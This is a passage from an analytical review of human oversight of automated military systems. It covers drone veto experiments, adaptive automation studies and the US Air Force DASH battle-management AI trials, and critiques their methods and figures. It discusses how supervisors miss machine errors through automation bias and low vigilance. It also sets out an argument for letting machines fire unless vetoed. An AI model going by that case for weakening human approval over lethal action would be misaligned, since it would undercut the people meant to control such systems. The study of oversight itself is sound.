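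A trigger therefore has to avoid switching tracks back and forth between officer and software, which a simple threshold can easily cause. After the takeover, the officer in the example is busy 62% of the time. If the software returns tracks whenever she is below 70%, it will return all 24 at once and put her back at 110%. It should instead estimate how busy she would be with the tracks back, and return them only when that estimate is low enough. A minimum time between changes would also help.

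The raised workload after a change could also cause the software to take over even more tracks, if it measures workload just after taking over the first ones. It would be safer to ignore measurements for a short time after each change, or to rely on the number of approaching tracks and make the change before the rush, when the officer has time to notice it.

Veltman and Jansen (2006) of TNO foresaw part of this problem in *The role of operator state assessment in adaptive automation*. They warn that operators continually adapt to the demands of their task, so the arrangement is likely to become unstable if the system adapts to them at the same time. For example, an officer who starts to work harder just as the software takes over may have too little to do, relax, and then get all the work back. In *Dynamic Task Allocation for Human-robot Teams*, Giele, Mioch and colleagues (2015) model a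 person working with a robot, and weigh the person's task load and the penalty for switching when choosing how much the robot should do by itself.

### Two recent testbeds

*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) presents STAR-SKY, a flight simulator for studying how a pilot and an AI system can pass control between them. The researchers are from Thales, the French air force academy's research centre and the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The participant flies a Rafale fighter on an attack mission, not an air defence mission, destroying several ground targets, refuelling in the air and avoiding surface-to-air missiles.

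Participants flew the mission with no assistance, with a simple autopilot that they could switch on, and with an AI system that suggested taking over the altitude and heading. They could accept or reject each suggestion, so under "dynamic" control the person still decided when to switch. These are the averages:

| Condition | Overall performance | Missed strikes | Flight time | NASA-TLX (out of 20) |
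|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 64.4% | 33.3% | 10.4 minutes | 14.4 |
| Autopilot | 81.3% | 12.5% | 10.5 minutes | 13.4 |
| AI suggestions | 88.8% | 8.3% | 9.3 minutes | 12.6 |

Everything except flight time improves from each row to the next, but Paul and colleagues do not report the number of participants, how much the results varied or any significance tests. The sample appears to have been very small. All the averages are consistent with eight flights per condition, which would mean four participants, since each flew every condition twice. With three targets per flight, the missed strikes would be 8, 3 and 2 out of 24, so there would have been one fewer miss with the AI suggestions than with the autopilot.

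Practice could also explain part of the improvement. Paul and colleagues list the flights in the order no assistance, autopilot, AI suggestions, then the same three again. If participants flew them in that order, they had two more flights of practice before each flight with AI suggestions than before the matching flight without assistance, and the mission hardly changed between flights.

STAR-SKY can also let the AI system take control by itself, but Paul and colleagues report no results for that mode or for the AI system flying alone. They also don't report how often pilots accepted a suggestion or what happened to their workload just afterwards. They propose recording takeovers in future experiments, and participants already wear sensors for heart activity, breathing and blood oxygen in the brain, so the testbed could measure the negative effect of switching that Rowan found.

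Another project with Thales concerns advice about which ships are dangerous. Cognitive Shadow is software that learns how an expert makes a certain kind of decision, then advises people facing similar ones. A newer version also estimates how reliable its advice is in each situation. Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) plan to test it in a simulated surveillance task. Their paper, *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, reports how people perform without it.

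The 35 participants, mostly students, completed a training scenario and three 12-minute scenarios. In every scenario they had to classify 30 vessels. Each vessel had seven features, such as whether its identification transponder was on, and participants counted how many were suspicious. Up to two suspicious features meant the vessel was friendly, three or four meant it was uncertain, and five or more meant it was suspect. The features changed twice during a scenario, so participants had to keep checking.

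Participants classified about 81% of the vessels correctly. Most of their errors underestimated the threat, which is the more dangerous mistake. They recognised at least 95% of friendly vessels in every scenario but only 60 to 75% of suspect ones, and tended to classify the rest as uncertain. Their workload averaged 258 out of 500 on five NASA-TLX scales and did not differ significantly between scenarios. They scored between 57% and 67% on true-or-false questions about the situation, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

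These figures leave plenty of room for improvement, but Schulze and colleagues have no results with the AI yet. In the next phase, participants will see a recommendation for each vessel they select, and in the phase after that, they will also see the software's confidence. The researchers will have to compare the same scenarios across phases, because accuracy without AI differed by 8 points between the easiest and hardest scenarios. They will also have to exclude very low scorers in the same way, since they left out four this time.

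The rule for classifying vessels is another difficulty, because a short program could apply it without error by counting suspicious features, and a person could not improve on that. Cognitive Shadow would have to learn the rule from people's decisions, and Schulze and colleagues intend to train it on the data from this first phase. Training can remove random slips, but if most participants call a suspect vessel uncertain, the software may learn the same mistake.

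## Supervising several unmanned vehicles: approval, veto and lost awareness

The naval experiments mostly measured how well people identified ships and aircraft. An operator supervising several armed drones must also decide whether each shot should go ahead, while the other drones keep flying. Alternatively, the software can fire unless she vetoes the shot. In an MIT experiment with four simulated aircraft, this arrangement did best on several measures, but operators sometimes failed to veto strikes on targets that had been withdrawn from their orders.

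### Four aircraft and one operator

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, asked one person to supervise four self-flying drones and destroy 19 targets in 30 minutes. Each target had a 10-second window for arming the weapon, followed by a 20-second window for firing it. Orders changed during the mission and could add a target, remove one or send a drone back to base.

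This was a strike on enemy air defences, so the operator could see her schedule up to 15 minutes ahead, whereas an air defence crew doesn't know when the next intruder will come. In both jobs, though, one person watches several weapons, has seconds to act, and may learn at the last moment that a target is off limits. Mitchell and colleagues use a ship's air warfare coordinator as an example of someone who could be too busy to call off a shot at an airliner.

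The researchers tested four versions of the operator's display:

- *Text table:* the schedule appears as a list of times, and the operator arms and fires by hand.
- *Timeline:* the same schedule appears as coloured bars, and she still arms and fires by hand.
- *Timeline with advice:* the software also highlights periods when several drones will need her at once, and suggests which deadline to postpone.
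- *Veto only:* the software arms and fires on schedule. A box with a countdown appears up to 30 seconds before each action, and she can use it to stop the action.

The last version is management by exception. None of the others is strictly management by consent, because the software never proposes a shot and waits for approval. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell still treat the version with advice as the closest equivalent to consent. They contrast its poor results with an earlier study by Ruff and colleagues in which consent did best. But the advice was about the timetable, not whether to fire, so the experiment compares manual firing with automatic firing subject to a veto and provides little evidence about approval.

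Twelve people took part, most of them officer cadets or serving air force officers, with only three people for each version. Everyone played a quiet session with 7 changes of plan and a busy one with 13. The p-values below are for differences between the four versions:

| Measure | Best | Worst | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance score | Veto only | Timeline with advice | .076 |
| Total time that drones waited for the operator | Veto only | Timeline with advice | .018 |
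| Waiting because the operator had lost track | Veto only | Timeline with advice | .144 |
| Workload on NASA-TLX | Veto only, timeline | Timeline with advice, text table | .779 |
| Speed of answering questions by text message | Timeline | Text table | .002 |
| Strikes on withdrawn targets | Timeline, timeline with advice | Text table, veto only | .878 |

The strongest evidence for the veto concerns waiting time. Across all sessions, at least one drone was waiting for the operator for an average of 346 seconds, about a fifth of the mission. The wait was shortest when the software did the firing, as might be expected, since a drone that fires by itself doesn't have to wait for the operator.

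The performance score is weaker evidence. It ran from 0 to 1,000 and averaged 734 over all sessions. The only significant difference between any two versions was in the busy session, where people with a veto outscored people with advice (p = .032). People with a veto did not score significantly higher than people who fired by hand with a table or a plain timeline.

The advice did harm because operators used it too much. They could ask headquarters to postpone a deadline. Headquarters almost always agreed when asked 15 minutes ahead, but never at the last moment. The highlighted periods led operators to try to rearrange the whole schedule, and other drones sat idle while they negotiated. One operator made 41 such requests in a single session. Mitchell and colleagues note that this result may be specific to their design, which showed a conflict 15 minutes away as prominently as one that was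 nearly certain.

Some people in the busy session had too much to do. One operator lost track of a drone and left it circling for over seven minutes, so it missed its last three targets, but he handled two of the others well. Another tried to keep all four drones going and missed six targets. Giving up on a drone was the better choice here, but in air defence it could leave one side of a base open to attack.

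### Strikes on withdrawn targets

Operators or their software destroyed eight targets, one in the quiet sessions and seven in the busy ones, after a message had told the operator to leave them alone. Mitchell and colleagues call these targets "friendly" in their summary, but they were ordinary targets in the simulation.

Each person had nominally two chances to make this mistake in the quiet session and three in the busy one, for a total of 60 chances across 12 people. About 13% of these ended in a wrong strike, and the busy session was significantly worse (p = .034).

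The text table led to the most wrong strikes, followed by management by exception and then the two timelines with manual firing. The published description would fit three wrong strikes in the busy sessions with the table, two with management by exception and one with each timeline, and differences that small could easily be due to chance.

Cummings and Mitchell suspect *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what a computer proposes without looking for evidence against it. This is plausible, because under a veto a wrong strike goes ahead if the person does nothing. However, people with the text table had to arm and fire on the withdrawn target themselves, and they did so at least as often. Some wrong strikes under the veto may have had the same cause as theirs, such as a busy person missing a message or reading it too late.

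People with the veto correctly cancelled 13 attacks, five through the countdown box and eight by removing the target from the drone's route. Mitchell and colleagues take the route changes as a sign of deeper understanding. A simpler explanation is that the box appeared only in the last 30 seconds, and someone who has just read an order to spare a target has no reason to wait for it. Either way, letting a supervisor rule out a target in advance helps, and air defence systems could allow this for known friendly aircraft.

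The scoring also affects how good the veto looks. It deducted 45 points for a wrong strike, the same number an average target earned. If a commander considered one wrong strike as bad as ten missed targets, the ranking of the four displays could change.

### Who gets credit for awareness

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that people with the veto understood the current situation better than the others, but were no better at predicting what would happen next. This result seems to contradict the usual worry that automation reduces awareness, but it may be due to how the researchers measured awareness.

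The researchers sent each operator 12 questions per session, such as how many deadlines would start in the next five minutes. The answers did not agree with observers' ratings of the same sessions, so the researchers dropped the questions and kept the ratings. Half of the rating for current understanding depended on how long drones lingered at targets because the operator had lost track. When the software fires on time, a drone lingers less even if the operator knows nothing about it, so the software's work raised operators' ratings.

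The later paper makes the finding look stronger than it is. In it, Cummings and Mitchell attribute the awareness results to the text-message questions, but the p-values are identical to those in the 2005 report for the observers' ratings. They probably described the wrong measure.

The researchers claim that lost awareness limits how many vehicles one person can supervise, however autonomous the vehicles are. Lost awareness accounted for 63% of waiting time in the quiet session and 72% in the busy one, and people with more of it scored much lower (r = −0.89). Part of that correlation is built into the measures, because a missed target both added 30 seconds of waiting time and lowered the score. The limit is a reasonable inference, but the experiment did not test it because the number of drones was always four.

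### Which part of the job to automate

Endsley and Kaber tested the effect of automation on awareness more directly in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Thirty people did a simulated control task. The researchers split the task into monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and assigned each to the person, the computer or both. Sometimes the automation failed and the person had to take over.

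During normal operation, people benefited most when the computer carried out the chosen option. When the automation failed, they recovered better if they had been carrying out the actions themselves.

A likely reason is that someone who carries out an action sees its result, whereas someone who has only been watching must first work out what the machine was doing. If it took 10 seconds to do this for each of five defending drones, the operator would need 50 seconds before she could give her first useful command. That is half of the roughly 100 seconds an intruder needed to arrive in the airport simulation.

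When people and the computer shared the work more evenly by generating options jointly, they did significantly worse than either did alone. This resembles the problem with advice in the four-aircraft experiment, although the tasks were different. Someone who gets suggestions while making her own plan has to spend time comparing the two.

Automating the selection of an option reduced reported workload and improved situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. Automation can therefore reduce workload without reducing awareness. Whether it does depends on which function the computer takes over and whether the person has other ways to stay informed.

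The four-aircraft experiment tested only the first half of this problem. Its firing software never broke down and always followed the plan, so the operator had to notice when the plan was out of date. An operator who can do that may still be unable to take over from a machine that has failed.

### Base defence with a dozen vehicles

Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory and their partners divided the work differently. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) describes a control station for unmanned vehicles that defend a base. The operator calls a "play", such as taking a closer look at a suspicious truck, and the software recommends which vehicle to send and plans its route.

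The operator therefore delegates vehicle allocation and route planning, but still decides what the vehicles should achieve. Draper and colleagues found that this helped operators manage a dozen simulated vehicles effectively. That is three times as many as in the MIT experiment, but the numbers aren't directly comparable, because calling a play takes much less attention than meeting a 20-second firing window.

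An autonomous teammate could also take over whole tasks. If the operator hands them over one at a time, she can keep the ones that need judgement, but deciding who does what adds to her work. Fixed roles avoid this extra work, but a rush of tasks in her role could overwhelm her while the software is idle. This is the same trade-off as in the naval work on adaptive automation, where changing the division of labour also took effort.

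There is some evidence that a person can improve on planning software. Cummings, How and colleagues had people guide automated planners for a network of unmanned vehicles that searched for, tracked and neutralised targets. The people set goals and left the detailed planning to the software, and their guidance improved the system's performance by 50% in the best case. The airport study did not measure this kind of gain, from people taking part during the mission.

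The researchers expected people to help because such planners can be brittle when something unforeseen happens. If that explains the gain, a human supervisor's value will depend on how many surprises the simulation contains, and she would look unnecessary in a base-defence exercise where every vehicle behaves as expected.

### More agents, different agents and visible reasons

Supervising more machines is harder even when the total amount of work stays the same. In *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments with students at Tsinghua University in Beijing. One agent recommended which unmanned vehicle to send on a search, and the student checked the recommendation against information that arrived late. The other kept a vessel on course, and the student decided whether to leave it alone, watch it more closely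 or take over.

In the first experiment, 12 students completed the same number of tasks either with one agent at a time or with two at once. In the second, 22 students saw either just the agents' output or also some of the reasoning behind it. These are averages over agents of the same type and of different types:

| Condition | Workload (NASA-TLX) | Self-rated awareness | Self-rated loss of touch | Correct decisions |
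|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 39.8 | 25.0 | 12.7 | not reported |
| Two agents at once | 48.3 | 16.6 | 15.9 | not reported |
| Output only | 42.1 | 17.5 | 13.8 | 74.5% |
| Output with reasoning | 36.4 | 22.6 | 11.8 | 82% |

Watching two agents at once raised workload by 8.5 points and lowered awareness by a third. Part of the second effect may be the first one counted again. The awareness questionnaire, called SART, asks about understanding ($U$), the demand on attention ($D$) and the supply of attention ($S$), and usually combines them as

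$$\text{awareness} = U - (D - S)$$

A student's awareness score falls when a task becomes more demanding, even if she understands it just as well. The students' ratings of how far they had lost touch with what the agents were doing also got worse (p < .001), so the effect is probably real. But all three measures rely on the students' own impressions.

Two agents of different types were slightly harder to supervise than two of the same type. Mixed pairs raised workload by 2.7 points in the first experiment (p = .03) and by 2.6 in the second (not significant, p = .09). When students watched two agents at once in the first experiment, their awareness was also lower with a mixed pair (15.1 against 18.2). An air defence operator who supervises both drones and missile launchers might have the same difficulty, but the effect of mixing types is small compared with that of watching two agents at once.

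Showing the reasoning made supervision easier and better. It helped on every measure, including the share of correct decisions, which rose by 7.5 points (p = .001). However, the extra display also reduced the students' work. With the first agent, it gave the intermediate scores that they would otherwise have had to calculate, and with the second, it helped them diagnose abnormal readings. Xu and colleagues' results therefore don't separate the benefit of understanding the machine from the benefit of having less work to do.

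An air defence display could show only "engage track 7", or it could add that track 7 has not answered the radio query and is descending towards the base. The added reasons give the operator something to check, but they take time to read, and she may have only a few seconds.

### When the supervisor can't judge the machine

The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 killed three airmen, two in a British Tornado and one in a US Navy F-18. Mitchell and colleagues mention them as the kind of error they wanted to measure. The Patriot crews' task was harder in one respect, because nobody told them that the missile on their screens was really an aircraft or did not exist, whereas operators in the study received a message, with a sound, when a target became off limits.

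To use a veto, a supervisor needs to know that a shot is coming and have some reason to think it is wrong. The tactical director in the F-18 shootdown had neither, because he did not realise that a ready launcher would fire at once, and the false track looked like a real missile.

Quiet watches make both kinds of knowledge harder to keep. If the machine is right 999 times out of 1,000, a supervisor who always agrees with it is right just as often, but she gets almost no practice at recognising the exception. After months of this, she may feel that she is supervising yet have no independent opinion about what the machine is doing. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns against this arrangement, in which an active controller becomes a passive monitor but is still held responsible for the outcome.

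Besides too little work, the causes of the shootdowns included the poor training and brittle automation that Hawley describes, and an unreliable identification system. Giving the crews more to do would not have fixed these problems, but it might have kept them better informed about the state of their own launchers.

### The case for letting the machine fire

The strongest reason to accept these risks is that waiting for a person's approval can also kill people. Suppose 12 missiles approach a city and all the firing decisions have to be made within 60 seconds. An operator who needs 8 seconds to approve each shot can approve only seven, so the other five missiles arrive unopposed. If the machine could have stopped four of those five, and each would have killed 20 people, then requiring approval led to 80 deaths, compared with two from mistakenly shooting down a two-seat jet.

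Cummings and Mitchell think management by exception may be unacceptable where a mistaken weapon release would have grave consequences, even if overall performance is higher. They think it may suit reconnaissance better. Their caution is sensible for a strike mission, because the drone can usually leave a doubtful target for later, but in air defence holding fire can let an attack through.

Hand control doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes either. In the MIT experiment, people who used the text table and fired by hand kept the drones waiting longer than people with a veto did, and they hit the most targets that had been withdrawn. An operator who has to approve 12 shots in a minute may well approve all of them without looking, in which case requiring her consent delays the shots without protecting against mistakes.

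The argument is much weaker when attacks are rare. If a machine mistook one friendly sortie in 4,000 for a missile, it would propose about ten wrong shots over the 41,000 sorties of the 2003 war. A supervisor who caught nine of them would still let one through, possibly when there was no attack to justify the risk. Requiring the supervisor's consent does little harm in these conditions, because a few seconds' delay matters only when something hostile is approaching.

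It therefore makes sense to require consent most of the time and switch to exception during a heavy attack. But everyone then has to know which mode the system is in, which was also the difficulty in the F-18 shootdown. Another option is to allow automatic fire only at tracks that behave like ballistic missiles, but the false track that led to the F-18's loss would have passed that test.

### Low workload and good oversight

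A low workload rating means that the operator felt she had capacity to spare, but it does not measure how she used that capacity. Spare capacity matters because an operator who is already overloaded will probably miss the moment to intervene.

Low workload accompanied good oversight in some experiments and doubtful oversight in another. When the Tsinghua agents showed their reasoning, students reported less workload and made better decisions. Endsley and Kaber also found lower workload and better awareness when the computer selected the option. In the MIT experiment, by contrast, people with the veto had some of the lowest workload ratings, but they answered text messages about as slowly as people who fired by hand from a table. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the people with the veto were working hard to keep up with what the software was doing. The group had three people, so one or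 two slow responders could also explain the result.

A team's success rate doesn't show whether its supervisor is paying attention. Suppose the software proposes 100 shots, 95 at attackers and 5 at friendly aircraft. An attentive supervisor vetoes 4 of the 5 wrong shots and, by mistake, 2 of the right ones. An inattentive supervisor vetoes nothing. If every shot hits, the inattentive supervisor's team stops all 95 attackers and the attentive one's stops 93. The inattentive supervisor probably reports a lower workload too, so she looks better on both measures even though her team shot down four more friendly aircraft.

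Researchers can tell these two people apart only if some of the machine's proposals are wrong and they count both how many of those the operator stops and how many good shots she blocks. They also need enough wrong proposals for a precise estimate. If supervisors catch 80% of them, a sample of 60 gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points, or more if the sample comes from only a few people. But frequent wrong proposals would keep operators more alert than a real watch does, so an experiment that measures oversight precisely will probably make it look better than it is in practice.

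## The US Air Force battle-management trials of 2025 and 2026

Since April 2025, the US Air Force has been testing AI planning software with serving military crews in trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The software produces options much faster than the crews do, and in one trial the best tool's plans were also sound more often. But most published figures compare the software with people, and few show whether crews perform better with the software than without it.

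### What battle managers do

Air battle managers direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. They judge what response each new object or event needs, choose the forces to carry it out, and arrange support such as refuelling. Air defence crews also judge threats and match weapons to them, sometimes using the same weapons. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, the options in DASH 2 included the Army's THAAD missile-defence batteries and the Navy's guided-missile destroyers.

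Battle management covers much more than defence. The DASH 2 scenario was an attack, in which friendly aircraft entered enemy territory, bombed or shot down their targets and left. Other trials included resupply and moving aircraft whose home base the enemy had damaged. Crews also have more time in battle management. Without software they took roughly 10 to 19 minutes over a problem, whereas the intruder in the airport study arrived in about 100 seconds. The results are therefore more relevant to planning a defence in advance than to the last minute of an interception.

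### From watching a crew to testing a tool

The team that runs the trials, under Colonel John Ohlund since DASH 2, works from a model that divides command and control into 52 decisions. Each trial in 2025 dealt with one of them and lasted about two weeks:

1. Crews work through a simulated battle without AI while developers watch.
2. The developers, from several companies and the Air Force itself, write software for the decision and improve it as the crews try it out.
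3. Crews face similar problems with the software, and the Air Force compares the results.

The session without software comes first because the developers need to see the work before they can help with it, so the crews have had more practice by the time they use the software. Suppose a crew takes 14 minutes per decision at first and 2 minutes with the software later, which is seven times faster. If by then the crew could have managed in 7 minutes without help, practice would have halved the time and the software would have made the crew only three and a half times faster. Another session without software at the end would show how much of the improvement came from practice.

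The developers learn during the trial too. In DASH 2 they often sat beside the crews in 45-minute test runs, and some played through the simulation themselves while airmen coached them. This is a sensible way to make useful software, but the final test then resembles the scenarios for which the developers tuned their tools, and the tools might do worse in an unfamiliar war.

### Two comparisons in the same press releases

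The main figures for 2025 come from three official releases: Henley's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025) and *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, and the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*.

| Trial and decision | Software against people | Crews with software against crews without |
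|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025: which actions to consider against a target | Over twice as many problems answered, three times as many valid solutions, similar errors | Average decision time fell seven-fold |
| DASH 2, July 2025: which weapon to use | Recommendations in under 10 seconds, 30 times as many options, similar accuracy | No figure |
| DASH 3, September 2025: how to carry out the mission | Best tool: under a minute, 97% viable. People: about 19 minutes, 48% viable | No figure |

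Only the last column can show augmentation, meaning that people do better with the AI than without it. The middle column could show that software is better at one step of the job, but not what happens when a crew has to read, check and act on its output.

DASH 1 therefore has the most relevant result, although the release gives neither the number of crews nor their times in minutes. The crews were American and Canadian. Four companies and an Air Force coding team wrote software to work out which actions against something on the battlefield were possible, permissible and desirable. The software found three times as many valid solutions as the people did, partly because it answered more than twice as many problems. Per problem answered, it found less than one and a half times as many valid solutions.

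In DASH 2, six companies and a military team built tools that ranked the weapons available against a target. The reports differ on how much faster the software was than the operators. Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that runs the trials, told The War Zone (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*) that the software took about 8 seconds and the operators 16 minutes. That makes the software 120 times faster, but Ohlund told DefenseScoop it was "sixteen-fold" faster. His number might describe whole crews using the software, or he might have mistaken the 16 minutes for a sixteen-fold difference.

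The counts of options also conflict. Claude said that the software produced 10 plans and the people 3. From his numbers, Breaking Defense (2025) calculated that the software made plans 400 times as fast. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If people produced 3 per problem, each tool produced about 100 times as many, but the official figure is 30 times. That figure may be an average across tools, or the sources may count different things as an option.

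None of these ratios says how much faster a crew becomes, because the software does only part of its work. Suppose a crew spends $p$ minutes producing options and $q$ minutes choosing among them and giving orders. If software does the first part $s$ times faster, then

$$\text{speed-up of the crew} = \frac{p + q}{p/s + q}$$

With 16 minutes for producing options and 3 minutes for everything else, software that produces options 120 times faster cuts the total from 19 minutes to just over 3, making the crew about six times faster. Even instant software would make the crew at most 6.3 times faster (19 / 3). The seven-fold improvement in DASH 1 is a much more believable gain for a crew than the hundredfold ratios from DASH 2. The gain shrinks further if the crew takes longer to check the software's options than its own.

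Senior Airman Besner Carranza, a participant in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that the process took his crew about 10 minutes in the baseline run and was much faster with the software, but he did not give a time for the run with the software.

### Faults that are easy to miss

The tools in DASH 2 made recommendations that would not have worked. In one example Claude gave, the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target from such a sensor. Breaking Defense described the errors as subtle. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, said the tools also produced inaccurate results or failed to recognise particular messages. He took this partly as a sign that the Air Force should organise its data better.

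This is consistent with the official claim that the software was about as accurate as people, because the crews made mistakes too. But the software's mistakes may be harder for an operator to catch. Anyone would notice if a tool sent a tanker to bomb a ship, but to reject the infrared weapon, an operator has to know what sensor it carries and consider the weather while more tasks arrive. Otherwise she may accept the choice because the computer made it, which is known as automation bias.

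One company's tool gave valid recommendations about 70% of the time. Ohlund estimated that a single change to its algorithm would have raised this above 90%. A tool that made 6,000 recommendations would give 1,800 invalid ones at 70%, and still give 600 at 90%.

The danger depends on where the bad options appear in the ranking. If a crew reads only the top 10 of 300 options, it hardly matters that many of the other 290 are useless, but a wrong first choice in one problem out of ten is serious. An accuracy figure for the first choice would be more useful to an operator than the rate for all the options, but the releases don't include one.

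Claude thinks the developers had too little time in two weeks to build in checks, and that later versions will account for factors such as weather. He still expects that a person will need to check the plans for the foreseeable future. Some tools already make checking easier by giving reasons for their rankings. In the Tsinghua experiment, students made better decisions when they could see an agent's reasoning, but a reason helps only if it includes the relevant fact. For example, "This weapon is in range" would be true of the infrared weapon but would not reveal the problem.

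### What the 97% and 48% measure

DASH 3 was about *courses of action*, plans that set out which forces do what, when and where. A plan to bomb a target, for instance, has to include the bomber's route, its fuel, aircraft to suppress air defences and perhaps a cyber attack. Six companies and one military team built the tools, and the operators came from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Besides airstrikes, the operators had to plan how to investigate a strange electromagnetic signal and protect a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

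In her release, Henley reports that the best tool's plans were 97% "viable and tactically valid", against 48% for people's plans, but she does not define those words. The headline claim that machine plans came up to 90% faster is lower than the times she gives imply, since going from 19 minutes to under one saves at least 94% of the time.

These results are for software alone and people alone, so they cannot show augmentation or synergy. A crew that approved every plan from the best tool would also score 97%, which leaves little room for improvement.

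The human figure of 48% viable plans may also understate how well crews would do, because a crew can make several plans for each problem. If it made three, and their errors were independent, at least one would be viable 86% of the time. The crew would still have to recognise the viable plan, but a trained crew might do this quite well.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reports that Ohlund, when asked about the comparison, agreed that the scenario was outside the operators' usual training. Most were used to air operations, and they had an hour to solve problems that also involved ships, space systems and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to use unclassified stand-ins for their normal networks and data, because getting new software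 approved for the real ones could take months.

Ohlund replied that the unfamiliarity was deliberate. The Air Force wants a network that connects all the services, so its battle managers will have to solve such problems. The AI tools had no military education or staff experience either, and both sides received the same briefing of roughly 20 pages, including the commander's aims and spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. People forgot or misremembered some of it under pressure, whereas the computer, Ohlund said, "does not forget".

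This is a reasonable defence of the test as a preview of future work. The test is weaker evidence that AI plans better than experts, because people scored 48% on problems that many of them had little training for. Separate scores for the problems that were standard Air Force tasks, such as planning an airstrike, would be a fairer test of expertise. The tool might still outscore people on those, but probably by less.

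It also leaves a difficulty for oversight, because people gain most from software when they don't know the options themselves. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance plane when he needs a sensor, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. A tool would help him by suggesting the satellite. But he also said that he lacks the training to make full use of other services' systems, so he may struggle to notice when a satellite is the wrong choice.

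The two sides prepared differently. The company behind the best tool had put all the data into a standard format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its algorithm could use. The tool's time of under a minute excludes this human work. In a long war, people would have to repeat it whenever the weapons or the commander's aims changed.

Reporting only the best tool also makes the software look better than it is. Suppose six tools each had a true viability rate of 80%, and judges marked 30 plans from each. By luck alone, the best of the six would score about 89% on average. This effect could explain some of the 49-point gap, but not all of it. The Air Force can fairly answer that it would buy the best tool, but it would then need to test that tool again on new problems, because luck in the first test would not carry over. The average score of the other tools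 would also show how much worse a crew might do with one of them.

The Air Force judged the plans itself. Its officers can recognise a workable plan, but the published accounts omit the marking criteria and whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Blind marking would be simple, since judges could receive all the plans in the same format. It would matter more for questions of tactical judgement than for clear errors, such as an aircraft running out of fuel.

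Ohlund said his team saw no *hallucinations*, which Henley defines as incorrect or irrelevant outputs from an AI system. Some of the unviable plans probably count under that definition. Ohlund may have meant only that no output contained invented facts, which would fit the other figures better.

DASH 3 doesn't show that developers had fixed the problem with the infrared weapon either. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff manually announced its effects, such as a closed airfield or a delayed flight. A tool could respond well to these announcements without accounting for which sensors work in cloud. Ohlund said weather was not a primary focus. But in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commands the squadron that hosts the trials, described it as something the scenarios needed to include.

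Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six tools was ready for use, and that producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Her description fits a team in which people finish the machine's plans. Comparing finished plans made with and without the machine's draft would measure such a team's performance directly.

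### Workload, trust and the final decision

The 711th Human Performance Wing, part of the Air Force Research Laboratory, collected data on workload and teamwork in DASH 2. The Department of War's release gives no workload scores, only the general finding that AI can speed up decisions while people stay at the centre. Henley's U.S. Air Force story on the July 2026 trial, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, also gives no NASA-TLX scores or other workload figures, although a photograph published with it shows specialists analysing operators' workload data. The story quotes the laboratory's Elizabeth Frost as saying that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's cognitive resources.

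Working faster doesn't necessarily reduce workload. The Dutch naval officers identified tracks faster with adaptive automation but rated their workload the same. If a battle manager uses the time she saves to handle five more tasks, she may be as busy as before, with less time to think about each one. Her work also shifts from devising plans to checking the AI's.

The evidence on trust is also anecdotal. Nguyen was sceptical at first but came to trust the software after seeing how quickly it produced a usable starting point. Participants in DASH 1 reported more confidence in their decisions. More trust improves decisions only if the software is reliable. The Air Force could test whether growing trust improves decisions by comparing how often crews accept bad recommendations and reject good ones on the first and last days of a trial.

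Ohlund distinguishes an operator *in the loop*, who helps to work out the decision, from one *on the loop*, who makes some final decisions while the computer makes, sorts and prioritises all the recommendations. Elsewhere, "on the loop" often means management by exception, in which the machine acts unless somebody stops it. Ohlund's version is closer to management by consent. Finney says that people will always make the final decisions, although software that cuts 300 options down to a short list has already done most of the choosing.

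### Joining tools from several companies

In May 2026, the Air Force combined the three decisions from 2025 in a larger trial called MASH (the M stands for Multi). The tools passed their results along a chain, which Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, describes:

1. One tool recommends what actions crews can take against a target.
2. Another ranks the weapons or other capabilities that suit each action.
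3. A third adds the supporting forces that the mission needs from start to finish.

In each simulation the three tools came from different developers. The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote an "orchestrator", software that lets the tools exchange data and shows the operator the same screen whichever company's tool is running. This makes it easier to replace a tool with a better one. Researchers could also use it to compare the quality of two tools' advice alone, because crews would see the same display with both.

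A chain of tools can also pass on mistakes. If each of three tools were right 97% of the time, and any mistake spoiled the final plan, 91% of plans would be sound. If each were right 70% of the time, 34% would be. Over the 13 steps that Ohlund mentions, 97% accuracy per step would leave 67% of plans sound. The true figures could be higher, because operators may catch an error between steps and a later tool may reject an impossible input, or lower, if the weapon tool performs badly when it receives another company's output instead of clean data.

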